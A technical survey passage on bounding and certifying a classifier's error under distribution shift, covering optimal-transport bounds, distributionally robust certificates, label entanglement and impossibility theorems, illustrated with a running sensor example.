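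The sampling version of the theorem by Redko and colleagues depends on the dimension d in a way that is easy to miss. Its correction terms shrink like 1/√n, but the result they come from applies only when n is at least N₀ · ε^−(d′ + 2), where ε is the desired accuracy, d′ is any number above d and N₀ is a constant. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, n must be more than a trillion times N₀.

A certificate can avoid this condition because the sampling error tends to be on the safe side. On average, the W1 distance between two samples is at least as large as the distance between their distributions. If all inputs lie in a region of diameter D, replacing one point changes the sample distance by at most D/n. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to other functions of independent observations, then gives, with 99% probability,

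true W1 ≤ sample W1 + D · √(ln(100) / n),

for n points in each sample. With 10,000 points, the correction is only 0.021 · D, whatever the dimension. But the dimension still inflates the sample distance itself. Two samples from the same 512-dimensional distribution can be so far apart that the bound is vacuous without any shift.

Computation is another obstacle. For two samples of 10,000 points, the transport table has 100 million cells, and exact solvers need on the order of n³ steps. The usual shortcut is entropic regularisation. It minimises

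transport cost − η · entropy,

where entropy measures how evenly the mass is spread over the table and η is a weight that the user chooses. The Sinkhorn algorithm solves this by rescaling the rows and columns of the table in turn until the totals are right. Each pass takes about n² steps and runs well on graphics processors. For a fixed η, the regularised value also needs far fewer samples in high dimensions, although this advantage fades as η shrinks and the value approaches W1.

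In the earlier two-by-two transport problem, the regularised table with η = 1 has 0.36 in its top left cell and a transport cost of 0.98, compared with 0.9 for the best table. This transport cost is safe to use in a certificate, because no coupling can have one below W1. The minimised value can be too low, because it also subtracts the entropy. Here it is −0.23, which is impossible for a distance. If the algorithm stops early, the row and column totals are slightly wrong, and even the transport cost may be too low.

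Sliced W1 projects the inputs onto many random directions, computes W1 along each and averages the results. On a line, the best coupling matches points in sorted order, so each direction takes about n log n steps. If the inputs are bounded, the sampling error shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension. But projection never lengthens distances, so sliced W1 never exceeds W1 and can be much smaller. If every input moves by 0.4 in the same direction in 512 dimensions, W1 is 0.4 and sliced W1 is about 0.014. A known factor can correct this for a pure translation, but the factor differs for other shifts. Sliced W1 is useful for comparing shifts, but a bound that uses it in place of W1 may be false.

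### Worst-case certificates within a transport radius

Another approach drops λ* and bounds the model's worst-case error over all joint distributions within transport distance ρ of the source, where the evaluator chooses ρ. The transport cost of moving an example is the distance between its old and new inputs if the label stays the same, and infinite if the label changes, so only the inputs can change.

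Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, build on a dual formula for the worst case. For a transport cost c, the largest average loss within radius ρ is

min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + source average of max over x′ [loss(x′, y) − γ · c(x, x′)] }.

Here γ is the penalty per unit of transport. An imagined adversary moves each source example (x, y) to the input x′ that maximises the loss minus the total penalty for the move.

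In the sensor example, the loss is 1 for a misclassified reading and 0 otherwise. Both source readings are 0.5 from the threshold, so moving either across it gains 1 and costs 0.5γ. The formula becomes

min over γ of { ργ + max(0, 1 − 0.5γ) }.

For ρ = 0.4, the minimum is 0.8, at γ = 2. The adversary's budget of 0.4 is enough to move 80% of the examples by 0.5 each. A radius of 0.4 therefore certifies an error of at most 0.8.

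*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) explains that the problem always has this form for misclassification, and credits earlier work by Ho-Nguyen and Wright. The adversary uses the budget on the examples that need to move least to be misclassified. If half the examples were 0.1 from the threshold and the rest 0.5, a budget of 0.1 would be enough to move all of the near half and a fifth of the far half across it, so the worst-case error would be 0.6.

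These distances are hard to find for a neural network. An attack may find a misclassified input but miss a nearer one, which makes the estimated worst-case error too low. Le and colleagues developed stronger attacks and tested them on three image data sets. They state that their result is a lower bound on the worst-case error, so it can show that a model is fragile but can't certify that it is safe.

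The dual formula has the same asymmetry. Any value of γ gives a valid upper bound, so a poor choice only loosens it, but a search that misses the worst x′ makes the result too small. Sinha and colleagues show that finding the worst x′ is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. With smooth units and a large enough γ, the inner problem has a single peak that gradient ascent can find. Large values of γ correspond to small radii, so Sinha and colleagues promise only small to moderate robustness.

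Their certificate adds a sampling term that depends on the complexity of the whole class of models, and they warn that the resulting bounds may be too large for security-critical use. In their plots for synthetic data and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the certificate is close to the worst loss found on test data. But they leave the sampling term out of these plots, and on MNIST the inner problem had the required shape for only 98% of training examples.

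Evaluating a finished model is easier in one respect, because the source average in the formula is an average of independent values if the evaluator fixes γ in advance and uses fresh source examples. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality then gives the same allowance as before, 0.048 for 1,000 examples.

Sinha and colleagues certify a smooth training loss, which is a poor guide to how many mistakes a model makes. Le and colleagues prove that for common losses, including cross-entropy, a model that makes no mistakes under any allowed shift can have a higher worst-case loss than a model that is wrong almost everywhere. Choosing the model with the lower certified loss can therefore mean choosing the less accurate one.

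### Certificates without a Lipschitz constant

Kumar and colleagues avoid the steepness of deep networks by adding random noise to each input before the model classifies it. If two inputs are close together, their noisy versions overlap heavily, so the model must treat them similarly on average, however steep it is. Let ψ(r) be a concave upper limit on the total variation between the noisy versions of two inputs a distance r apart. Then, for every target within radius ρ,

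|source accuracy − target accuracy| ≤ ψ(ρ).

The proof pairs source and target examples using the best label-preserving coupling. Within each pair, the probability of a correct prediction differs by at most ψ of the distance between the two examples. Because ψ is concave, the average of these bounds is at most ψ of the average distance. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, ψ(ρ) = erf(ρ / (2√2 σ)), where erf is the Gauss error function.

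With σ = 0.5, the noise pushes 16% of the sensor's source readings across the threshold. For ρ = 0.4, ψ is 0.31, so the certified error is 0.47 instead of 0.8. But the noise makes the model less accurate. On target A, where the original model makes no errors, the noisy one is wrong 23% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by changing colour, hue, brightness and saturation. They measured distance by the strength of the change instead of by differences between pixels, so a strong tint counts as a modest distance. Computing a certificate at 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. With noise designed for the purpose, they certified an accuracy of 87.1% under colour shifts of any size. These guarantees are useful for a known type of change, but they don't cover a target with different weather or different subjects,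 because no colour shift turns the source images into the new ones and the distance is infinite. Kumar and colleagues leave weather patterns to future work.

Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, need neither noise nor a Lipschitz constant. They choose a second distance R and prove that

target error ≤ adversarial error(R) + ρ/R.

The adversarial error is the share of source examples that have a misclassified point within distance R, including the example itself. If the average move is at most ρ, Markov's inequality limits the share of examples that move further than R to ρ/R. Among the other examples, only those counted in the adversarial error can end up misclassified, so the error after the shift is at most the adversarial error plus ρ/R. For the sensor, no source reading has a misclassified point closer than 0.5, so the adversarial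 error is zero for any R below 0.5. As R approaches 0.5, the bound approaches 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which is the exact worst case. *Concave Certificates* (2026) also links this pointwise measure of robustness to transport bounds.

Campi and colleagues illustrate the bound by drawing 500 points from a disc of radius 1 and taking the smallest convex shape around them as the prediction region. A new point outside the shape counts as an error. For ρ = 0.001, trying 30 values of R gives a bound of 0.209 at 99.9% confidence. The most harmful shift they constructed has an error of 0.118, so the bound is less than twice as large. With 2,000 points and ρ = 0.0001, the bound is 0.066 and the error is 0.037. This shape is easy to analyse, but computing a neural network's adversarial error is harder because it requires ruling out every misclassified point within distance R.

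### Choosing the radius

All these certificates depend on ρ, and the obvious choice, W1 between the source and target inputs, can make the certified error too low. For targets A and B, this choice gives ρ = 0.4 and a certified error of 0.8 for the original model, but the model is wrong on every example in target B.

The radius was too small. In target B, the sound parts (label 0) have moved from 0 to 1.4 and the cracked parts (label 1) from 1 to 0.4. These distances, 1.4 and 0.6, average 1.0, which is the label-preserving distance. The shorter coupling of the inputs moves every reading by 0.4, but it pairs sound parts with cracked ones.

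| | W1 between inputs | Label-preserving distance | Certified error at that distance | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target A** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Target B** | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Target C** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

Even with added noise, the certificate can fail if the radius is too small. With σ = 0.5, the noisy model has an error of 0.77 on target B, above the 0.47 certified for a radius of 0.4. At the correct radius of 1.0, the certificate is 0.84, which is valid but nearly vacuous.

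Every label-preserving coupling is also a coupling of the inputs, so the distance between the input distributions can never exceed the label-preserving distance. Unlabelled data can therefore show that a proposed radius is too small, once the evaluator has allowed for sampling error, but can't show that it is large enough. If the class frequencies change at all, for example when pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, the label-preserving distance is infinite and no finite radius covers the new distribution.

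Kumar et al. and Sinha et al. both use "covariate shift" for changes that preserve labels, but preserving labels is different from keeping P(y | x) fixed. If every sensor reading rises by 1, each part keeps its label, but P(y | x) changes because a reading of 1 now means a sound part instead of a cracked one. Conversely, when the share of cracked parts rose from 50% to 90% in the earlier example, P(y | x) stayed fixed, but the label-preserving distance was infinite.

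Justifying a radius requires information beyond the unlabelled data. For example, a manufacturer may know from the sensor's construction that its readings drift by at most 0.4 and that its polarity can't reverse. If the mix of parts is also known to stay the same, the evaluator can certify an error of at most 0.8.

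## Proofs: transport between joint distributions of inputs and labels

For target B, the cheapest coupling of the inputs pairs sound parts with cracked ones because its cost ignores labels. Koç, Soen and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation and Entanglement*, use a cost that includes them. They reduce each example to two entries, the model's prediction and the true label. Pairing a source example with a target example then costs the loss between their predictions plus the loss between their labels. For classification, the loss is 0 if two classes are equal and 1 if they differ. If J is the W1 distance between the source pairs and the target pairs under this cost, then

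target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + J.

The proof takes a few lines. Choose any coupling of source and target. If it matches a source example (x, y) with a target example (x′, y′), applying the triangle inequality twice gives

loss(h(x′), y′) ≤ loss(h(x′), h(x)) + loss(h(x), y) + loss(y, y′).

Averaging over the coupling turns the left side into the target error and the middle term on the right into the source error. The averages of the other two terms add up to the coupling's transport cost. Since this bound holds for every coupling, it holds for the one with the lowest transport cost.

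The proof requires a symmetric loss that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out cross-entropy. If a loss breaks the triangle inequality by at most a factor κ, a weaker bound holds, with the source error multiplied by κ². For squared error κ is 2, so the source error is multiplied by four. The proof doesn't require a class H, λ* or a limit on the model's slope.

In the sensor example the bound is exact for all three targets.

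| | (Prediction, label) pairs | J | Bound | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Source** | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | | | 0 |
| **Target A** | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Target B** | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Target C** | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bound is not exact in general. If the share of cracked parts rises from 50% to 90% and the model still makes no mistakes, 40% of the mass must move from (0, 0) to (1, 1) at a transport cost of 2 per unit. J is then 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, although the error is 0.

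Like λ*, however, J requires target labels. The later theorems in this family are all attempts to replace J with a quantity an evaluator can compute, plus a remainder.

### Predictions in place of the missing labels

Courty and colleagues fill the gap with the model's own predictions. They pair a source example (x, y) with a target input x′ at a cost of

α · |x − x′| + loss(y, h(x′)),

where the feature weight α sets how much distance counts against disagreement. Let W be the lowest average cost over all couplings and Π* the coupling that reaches it. Both are computable from labelled source data, unlabelled target data and the model.

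The rest of the theorem concerns an unknown reference function g in H, which should predict well on both source and target. It must also satisfy a condition that Courty and colleagues call probabilistic transfer Lipschitzness. For a slope s, the condition is

Pr[ |g(x) − g(x′)| > s · |x − x′| ] ≤ φ(s), with (x, x′) drawn from Π*.

The function g rarely changes at a rate above s between a source input and its matched target input, and φ(s) bounds how often it does. Unlike an ordinary Lipschitz condition, which covers all pairs of inputs, this one covers only matched pairs and allows exceptions.

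Suppose the loss changes by at most k per unit change in a prediction, g varies by at most M, and the feature weight is α = ks. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error(h) ≤ W + sampling term + source error(g) + target error(g) + kMφ(s).

Given s, an evaluator can compute W from samples. The sum of g's two errors takes the place of λ*, and it is at least λ* because g must satisfy an extra condition. The last term accounts for the matched pairs on which g changes too fast.

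The proof swaps the roles of model and label.

1. By the triangle inequality, the target error of h is at most the target error of g plus the average loss between h and g on target inputs.
2. That average loss is the error g would have if h's predictions were the true target labels. Compare it with g's source error along Π*. Within a matched pair, g's loss changes by at most k · |g(x) − g(x′)| + loss(y, h(x′)).
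3. By the slope condition, k · |g(x) − g(x′)| is at most ks · |x − x′|, except on a share φ(s) of the pairs, where it is at most kM. On average, g's loss therefore rises by no more than W + kMφ(s) between source and target.

These steps place no limit on the slope of h. The bound now depends on the slope of the unknown g instead of the constant K, which made the input-transport bounds useless for steep networks.

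### What the sensor data leave open

With absolute distance and absolute loss, k is 1 and the feature weight equals s. The model predicts 0 at 0.4 and 1 at 1.4 in both A and B. Moving every reading 0.4 to the right pairs each source label with an equal prediction, so W is 0.4s. The crossed coupling gives s + 1, which is always larger.

For target A, g can equal 0 on both sound readings and 1 on both cracked ones. It then doesn't change within a matched pair, so s and the bound can both be as close to 0 as we like. For target B, g has to rise from 0 to 1 between the readings 0 and 0.4, which are a matched pair. This requires a slope of 2.5, so the bound is 0.4 · 2.5 = 1. A smaller s lowers W for B but forces g to make errors, and the total stays at 1.

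| Slope s | W (A and B) | Best remainder for A | Best remainder for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Near 0** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **0.5** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **1** | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **2.5** | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who assumes s = 0.5 and no remainder certifies an error of 0.2 for both targets. This is right for A but badly wrong for B, and the evaluator cannot tell which case applies from unlabelled data, however much is available.

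The new cost lets W distinguish the harmful drift in target C from the harmless drift in target A. Half the HΔH-divergence is 0.5 for both, so it doesn't separate them. The model predicts 0 for both inputs in C, while half the source labels are 1, so every coupling mismatches labels on half the mass. W is 0.5 + 0.6s, and as s approaches 0, the bound approaches 0.5, the true error.

Courty and colleagues designed W as a training objective. Their method, joint distribution optimal transport (JDOT), alternates between finding the best coupling for the current model and refitting the model to the labels that the coupling carries over. Across twelve pairs of image collections, it raised average target accuracy from 83.9% to 89.0%. They usually set the feature weight to one over the largest distance between a source and a target point, and otherwise tuned it for accuracy. That is sensible for training,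 but in a certificate the weight has to match a slope that g actually satisfies, and good training results are not evidence that it does.

Training the sensor model to minimize W would not fix its predictions on target B either. The wrong predictions have a W of 0.4s, and the true labels have a W of s or 0.4s + 1, whichever is smaller. The wrong predictions therefore have the lower W at every positive slope.

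### The sampling term depends on dimension

In the theorem, the sampling term is

√[(2/c′) ln(2/δ)] · (1/√N_source + 1/√N_target),

where c′ is a constant that depends on the distributions. No dimension appears in it. But the proof takes the term from the same concentration result that Redko and colleagues used, with the same condition for an accuracy of ε:

N ≥ N₀ · max(ε^−(d′ + 2), 1),

where d′ exceeds the dimension of inputs and labels together. To get the term above, ε has to shrink like 1/√N. The right side of the condition then grows like N^(d′/2 + 1), faster than N itself, so the condition fails for large samples, which are the ones the theorem is meant to cover.

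For a finished model, the correction given earlier for W1 between inputs avoids this condition if the largest possible joint cost replaces the diameter. The correction applies only if nobody used the samples to train or choose the model. A model trained on W would need guarantees that account for the complexity of H, which Courty and colleagues leave to future work.

The sampling step contains a smaller error: it applies the triangle inequality to the joint cost, but the paper states that it uses squared Euclidean distance throughout, and squared distances can violate that inequality. The sensor example avoids the problem by using unsquared distance.

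### Entanglement

Koç and colleagues take another route from J to something computable. They build a coupling in two stages. The first matches source and target predictions as cheaply as possible, without looking at labels. The second takes each matched pair of predictions and couples the labels that occur with them, again as cheaply as possible. The result is a legitimate coupling, so its cost can't be below J. This gives

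target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + V + E,

where V is the W1 distance between the model's predictions on source and target, and E is what they call label entanglement:

E = average over matched predictions (p, p′) of W1(source labels given p, target labels given p′).

Entanglement measures how much the labels differ between examples whose predictions the coupling matches. For target B, V is 0 because the model still predicts each class half the time. But parts predicted as 0 are sound in the source and cracked in the target, so E is 1. For target A, both terms are 0.

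Splitting J can loosen the bound. For target C, V and E are both 0.5, so the bound is 1, twice the joint bound. Coupling the labels before the predictions gives a second bound, in which the distance between class frequencies replaces V and a "prediction entanglement" replaces E. This second bound is 0.5 for C. Koç and colleagues prove that the two bounds never differ by more than a factor of three.

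E depends on target labels, so nobody can compute it for an unlabelled target or include it in a training objective. Developers instead minimise the source error plus V, which can increase E. If the coupling matches a source image of one class with a target image of another, training still pulls their predictions together.

How much is hidden in E becomes clear from an inequality in the other direction, which Koç and colleagues also prove:

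E ≤ target error(h) + source error(h) + V.

Together with the bound itself, this means that E differs from the target error by at most source error(h) + V. For example, if a model has a source error of 0.02 and its predictions have shifted by 0.03, its entanglement is within 0.05 of the target error. Entanglement is therefore nearly equal to the unknown target error when a model does well on the source and its predictions look stable, which is when an evaluator would most like to trust the model.

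### What the experiments found

Koç and colleagues trained small networks to minimise source error plus V, then used target labels to estimate E. The loss was the Euclidean distance between the predicted probabilities and the true class, which can reach 1.41. USPS is a second set of handwritten digits, MNIST-M places MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, and SVHN contains photographed house numbers. Portraits contains American yearbook photographs classified by sex; those up to 1974 are the source and later ones are the target. In the last row, the target is CIFAR-10 with artificial fog, frost and snow.

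| Source → target | Source error + V | E | Sum | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST → USPS, convolutional** | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| **MNIST → USPS, fully connected** | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| **MNIST → MNIST-M** | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| **SVHN → MNIST** | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| **Portraits** | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| **CIFAR-10 → corrupted** | 0.77 | 0.58 | 1.35 | 1.13 |

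The full sum is above the true error in every row, as the theorem requires, and is rarely more than twice as large. The part that needs no target labels is below the true error in five of the six rows. On Portraits, the source error was 0.09 and the predictions had shifted by only 0.02, but the target error was 0.29. The figures are approximate because the software computed a regularised distance of order 2 instead of W1, and the estimates of E are averages over small batches.

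They also report that training methods with higher entanglement tended to have lower target accuracy. The inequalities make this correlation likely whenever source error and V are small, so it supports the measurements more than it explains the failures.

The outcome depended heavily on the network. In separate runs with cross-entropy as the loss, a fully connected network trained on MNIST alone reached 16% accuracy on USPS, and adding V to the objective raised this to 59%. A convolutional network on the same data improved only from 84% to 86%. On SVHN → MNIST, a different convolutional network fell from 64% to 11%. JDOT also had mixed results, improving one network from 48% to 69% on MNIST-M but lowering the same design from 65% to 48% on SVHN → MNIST.

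A small λ* did not prevent such failures. On corrupted CIFAR-10, a network trained with labels from both source and target was 75% accurate on the source and 87% on the target, so a good joint classifier existed. A network trained to minimize source error plus V was 9.7% accurate on the target, about the same as guessing among ten classes.

Koç and colleagues suggest that a stronger condition, which they call close conditionals, had failed. It requires that some classifier with low source error also give similar predictions to source and target examples of each class. When they trained for this directly, with target labels, the network again ended near chance on the corrupted images. That may be a failure of training, since they also argue that a large enough network with a small λ* can be extended to meet the condition. Their theorem linking λ* to the condition is also weak here, because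 with ten equally frequent classes it only limits the close-conditionals figure to 11 times the joint error.

### Label shift

A change in class frequencies puts a floor under entanglement. Koç and colleagues prove that

source error(h) + V + E ≥ W1 between source and target class frequencies.

In the earlier example of perfect alignment, where one class made up half the source and 90% of the target, source error and V are both 0, so E must be at least 0.4. This matches the 40% found by counting predictions.

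They also prove an upper bound, assuming the shift is gradual. Each target class must be a mixture of groups that lead away from the source class in small steps, as photographs might from one decade to the next, and the model's predictions must change only slightly at each step. For 0–1 loss, a change of δ in class frequencies then adds at most 4δ to the limit on E. If pneumonia rises from 0.1% to 5% of patients, δ is 0.049, so this adds at most 0.196. Because the assumption concerns target classes, unlabelled data can't confirm it.

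Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, treat changes in class frequencies and changes within classes together. Their bound replaces λ* with the lowest source error in H, multiplied by 1 + R, where R is the largest factor by which any input-label pair is more likely in the target than in the source. If the share of cracked parts rises from 50% to 90% and nothing else changes, R is 1.8, so a best source error of 5% contributes 0.14 to the bound. The theorem assumes R is finite, which rules out target pairs that the source never produces. The bound also keeps a term for the difference between the source and target labelling rules, which Rakotomamonjy and colleagues describe as not directly controllable.

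Their method reweights the source to match estimated target class frequencies. It estimates these frequencies by dividing the target inputs into clusters and using transport to assign each cluster to a source class. The estimate is correct if the optimal assignment matches every class with itself. A sensor with reversed polarity violates this condition. If 90% of the parts in target B were cracked, 90% of the readings would be 0.4. The method would assign those readings to the sound class and estimate that 10% of parts were cracked.

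*Incorporating Importance Weighting in Optimal Transport Based Domain Alignment* proposes a looser training objective that requires the target features to lie within the natural variation of the source features, but not to match their distribution. This avoids the floor that exact alignment creates, but the accuracy guarantee again depends on assumptions about the shift.

### A unified bound and the data it requires

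Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, apply the two-stage construction to inputs instead of predictions. They first find the best coupling of source and target inputs and then compare the label distributions at the two ends of each matched pair. For a K-Lipschitz score and absolute loss, the bound is

target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + K · W_β + C,

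where W_β is the regularised transport distance between inputs, with weight β on the entropy term, and C, the concept shift, is the average W1 distance between the label distributions in matched pairs. Other losses multiply the last two terms by constants. Chen and Xia measure entropy relative to independent pairing, which can only add to the cost, so W_β is never below W1.

The theorem contains no λ*, and it holds without overlap because it doesn't depend on what the source rule would be at inputs the source can't produce. For the score that equals the sensor reading between 0 and 1, with β negligible, K · W_β is 0.4 for both A and B. C is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the bound on the score error is 0.4 for A and 1.4 for B.

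Without regularisation, the optimal coupling may not be unique. Suppose every reading rises by 1, so sound parts go from 0 to 1 and cracked parts from 1 to 2. Moving every reading up by 1 has an average cost of 1, but so does leaving the mass at 1 in place and moving the rest from 0 to 2. The first coupling pairs sound parts with sound and cracked with cracked, so C = 0. The second pairs sound parts with cracked ones, so C = 1. With any positive β, the optimal coupling is unique, an even mixture of the two, and C = 0.5. The division of a shift into a change in the inputs and a change in the rule therefore depends on the coupling as well as the data.

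The title calls the bound estimable, and the conclusion of the 2025 paper promises "accurate pre-deployment error prediction". The definitions show which data this takes. An evaluator can compute the source error from labelled source data, K from the model, and W_β from inputs alone. The estimate of C is

Ĉ = Σ P(i, j) · |y(i) − y(j)|,

where P is the best coupling of the two samples of inputs, y(i) is the label of a source example and y(j) the label of a target example. The published algorithm, DataShifts, accordingly takes labelled samples from both sides as its input. Without target labels it can return the distance between inputs but neither C nor the bound.

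The 2026 version keeps this requirement. Chen and Xia compare ten bounds in it and mark only their own as estimable. But an evaluator who has target labels can also estimate an upper bound on λ* by training one classifier on both sets and adding its two errors on fresh data. The evaluator could also use the labels to measure the target error of h directly.

Even with labels, the result is an estimate. Chen and Xia correct the inflated distance between high-dimensional samples by splitting each sample in half and subtracting the distance between halves of the same sample. The corrected estimate is more accurate, but it loses the safety margin and can fall below the true distance. They guarantee that it is close to the true distance only for samples above some unspecified size.

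The error in Ĉ, by contrast, is safe because Ĉ overestimates C. If 10% of labels on each side are random mistakes and nothing has shifted, matched labels still differ 18% of the time, so Ĉ is about 0.18 when C is 0.

The method can help diagnose why a model failed on labelled target data by suggesting whether the inputs or the labelling rule changed more. Chen and Xia themselves describe DataShifts as a tool for explaining performance under shift.

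### Term by term against the Ben-David bound

Each value in the table is the part that an evaluator can compute without target labels plus the part that depends on them. For Courty and colleagues, s is close to 0. The values for Chen and Xia refer to the error of the gentle score, whose true values are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3. The other values refer to the share of misclassified parts.

| Bound | Without target labels | Only with target labels | A | B | C |
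|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben-David and colleagues** | source error, ½ d | λ* | 0.5 + 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 | 0.5 + 0 |
| **Koç and colleagues, joint** | source error | J | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0.5 |
| **Koç and colleagues, split** | source error, V | E | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0.5 + 0.5 |
| **Courty and colleagues** | W, once s is chosen | s, φ(s), errors of g | 0 + 0 | 0 + 1 | 0.5 + 0 |
| **Chen and Xia** | source error, K · W_β | C | 0.4 + 0 | 0.4 + 1 | 0.6 + 0 |

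The computable part is the same for A and B in every row, as it must be for targets with identical unlabelled data.

Joint couplings improve the computable part in other ways. W and V respond to changes in the model's predictions but, provided s is small, not to input changes that leave those predictions the same. They separate A from C, which the HΔH-divergence doesn't. Neither term requires searching over pairs of classifiers or limiting the model's slope. However, W and V also rise when class frequencies change and the model is still right.

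Like the Ben-David bound, this one has a term that depends on target labels. In the Ben-David bound, that term is a property of the best classifier in H, so knowledge of the task can support an assumption about it, as with the product reviews. Here the term is entanglement, which is a property of the model under evaluation. If that model has few source errors and steady predictions, assuming that its entanglement is small is close to assuming that its target error is small.

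An engineer seems more likely to know the slope s used by Courty and colleagues. A manufacturer who can rule out reversed polarity, and knows that the mix of parts hasn't changed, may reasonably set s close to 0 for the sensor. The bound for target A then drops almost to 0, compared with 0.5 from Ben-David and colleagues and 0.8 from the worst-case certificate. But s can be close to 0, with no remainder, only if matched parts have the same label. Anyone who knows the labels match can read the target labels off the coupling and count the model's errors without a bound.

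## Proofs of impossibility, and assumptions that make the error knowable

A label-free rule uses only the model, the source data and the target inputs, so it gives the same answer for two targets that differ only in their labels, such as A and B. Since the model's error is 0 on A and 1 on B, any label-free estimate is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. A label-free certificate that holds with 99% probability for both targets must return at least 1 for B with 99% probability. It then does the same for A, where it is useless because the error is 0.

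If labels can have any relation to inputs, then for any model, some labelling of the target data makes it always right and another makes it always wrong. To narrow the range of possible error, an evaluator has to assume a link between source and target that rules out some labellings.

### Learning a model and evaluating one

Most impossibility theorems in this field are about learning a classifier for the target from labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs, not about evaluating a finished model.

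If a model can be learned reliably for the target data, other models can be evaluated on that data too. When a learner is sure to return a classifier g with a target error of at most 2%, the share of target inputs on which g and the model h disagree is within 2 percentage points of h's error. But evaluation is sometimes possible even when learning isn't, so a proof that learning is impossible doesn't by itself rule out evaluation. Suppose an engineer knows that half the target parts are cracked, but not which readings they produce. The engineer can't learn to find the cracked parts, but does know that a model that calls every part sound has an error of exactly 50%.

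### Covariate shift cannot replace a small divergence or a small λ*

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine three common assumptions: covariate shift, a small HΔH-divergence and a small λ*. A small divergence and a small λ* are together enough for domain adaptation, as the Ben-David bound implies. They prove that covariate shift can't replace either one.

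Their construction for a small divergence uses inputs that alternate along a line. For example, the source could be 100 sensor readings, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 199, all from sound parts, and the target the readings 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 200. H is the class of thresholds. Any interval contains at most one more reading from one set than from the other, so half the divergence is only 0.01. The target parts are either all sound or all cracked. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because source and target share no readings, and the unlabelled data are the same. A classifier that is wrong on a share e of the target in one case is wrong on 1 − e in the other, so whatever the learner returns is wrong at least half the time in one of them. The cases differ in λ*, which is 0 if the target parts are sound and 0.99 if they are cracked, but can't be computed without target labels.

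To keep λ* small, they use classifiers that predict class 1 below a threshold and class 0 above it. Source inputs spread from 0 to 1 and have label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 from there to 0.95, and label 1 again above 0.95. All target inputs lie above 0.95, where they alternate with the source inputs. If the target labels are all 1, a threshold of 1 is right on the whole target and wrong on 10% of the source. If they are all 0, a threshold of 0.85 is right on the whole target and wrong on 5% of the source. λ* is therefore at most 0.10 in both cases, but any classifier's errors on the two targets again add up to 1. The divergence is large this time, with half of it equal to 0.95.

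The same example shows that reweighting, a popular remedy that gives more weight to source examples resembling the target, can fail. Here it means learning from the top 5% of the source, where every label is 1. The resulting classifier is perfect on one target and always wrong on the other. Ordinary training on the whole source gives the opposite result on each target.

Both proofs also apply to evaluation because they use two targets with opposite labels. If a fixed model has an error of e on one, it has an error of 1 − e on the other, so a certificate that covers both must be at least 0.5. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues point out that the examples don't depend on a lack of overlap. The source could give every missing input a tiny probability, and samples of realistic size would still miss those inputs.

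### When the data determine the error

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider an evaluator who knows the source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly. They prove that this evaluator can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible P(y | x) there.

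If only one rule is possible, it determines the error of every classifier. Conversely, suppose two rules fit everything the evaluator knows, and one makes class 1 more likely than the other does throughout some region. Take two classifiers that agree outside the region, while inside it one predicts 1 and the other predicts 0. The gap between their errors depends on how common class 1 is in the region, so it differs between the two rules. At least one of the classifiers must then have a different error under each rule.

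The theorem applies to methods that must work for every classifier. A method for one particular model may need less information, as with the model that labels every part as sound, but the engineer still had to know the class frequencies in that case.

Some systems return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* studies sets that must contain the true label for, say, 90% of the examples in each class. Its impossibility result compares two targets with the same inputs. Suppose one region holds 20% of the inputs, and all of them belong to class c in the first target but none in the second. In both targets, examples of class c outside the region make up another 5% of all the data. To cover 90% of class c in the first target, a rule must include c in the sets for at least 87.5% of the region's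 inputs. A label-free rule returns the same sets on the second target because the inputs are the same, but c is never the right label in the region there, so the sets contain at least 0.175 unnecessary labels on average across all inputs.

A prediction set that contains every label is always valid, just as an error bound of 1 is, so missing information makes the sets larger, not wrong. The result concerns prediction sets, not error rates. It doesn't rule out useful label-free sets under covariate shift, label shift or another stated link between source and target. The paper also works out how many target labels would make up for not having such a link.

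### Covariate shift with overlap

Covariate shift and overlap together do determine the error. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong at input x. It depends only on the prediction at x and on P(y | x), which are the same in source and target. Therefore

target error = Σ P_target(x) · e(x) = Σ P_source(x) · w(x) · e(x), with w(x) = P_target(x) / P_source(x).

The last sum is the source error with each example weighted by w(x), which is called importance weighting. It needs overlap because computing w(x) requires dividing by the source probability.

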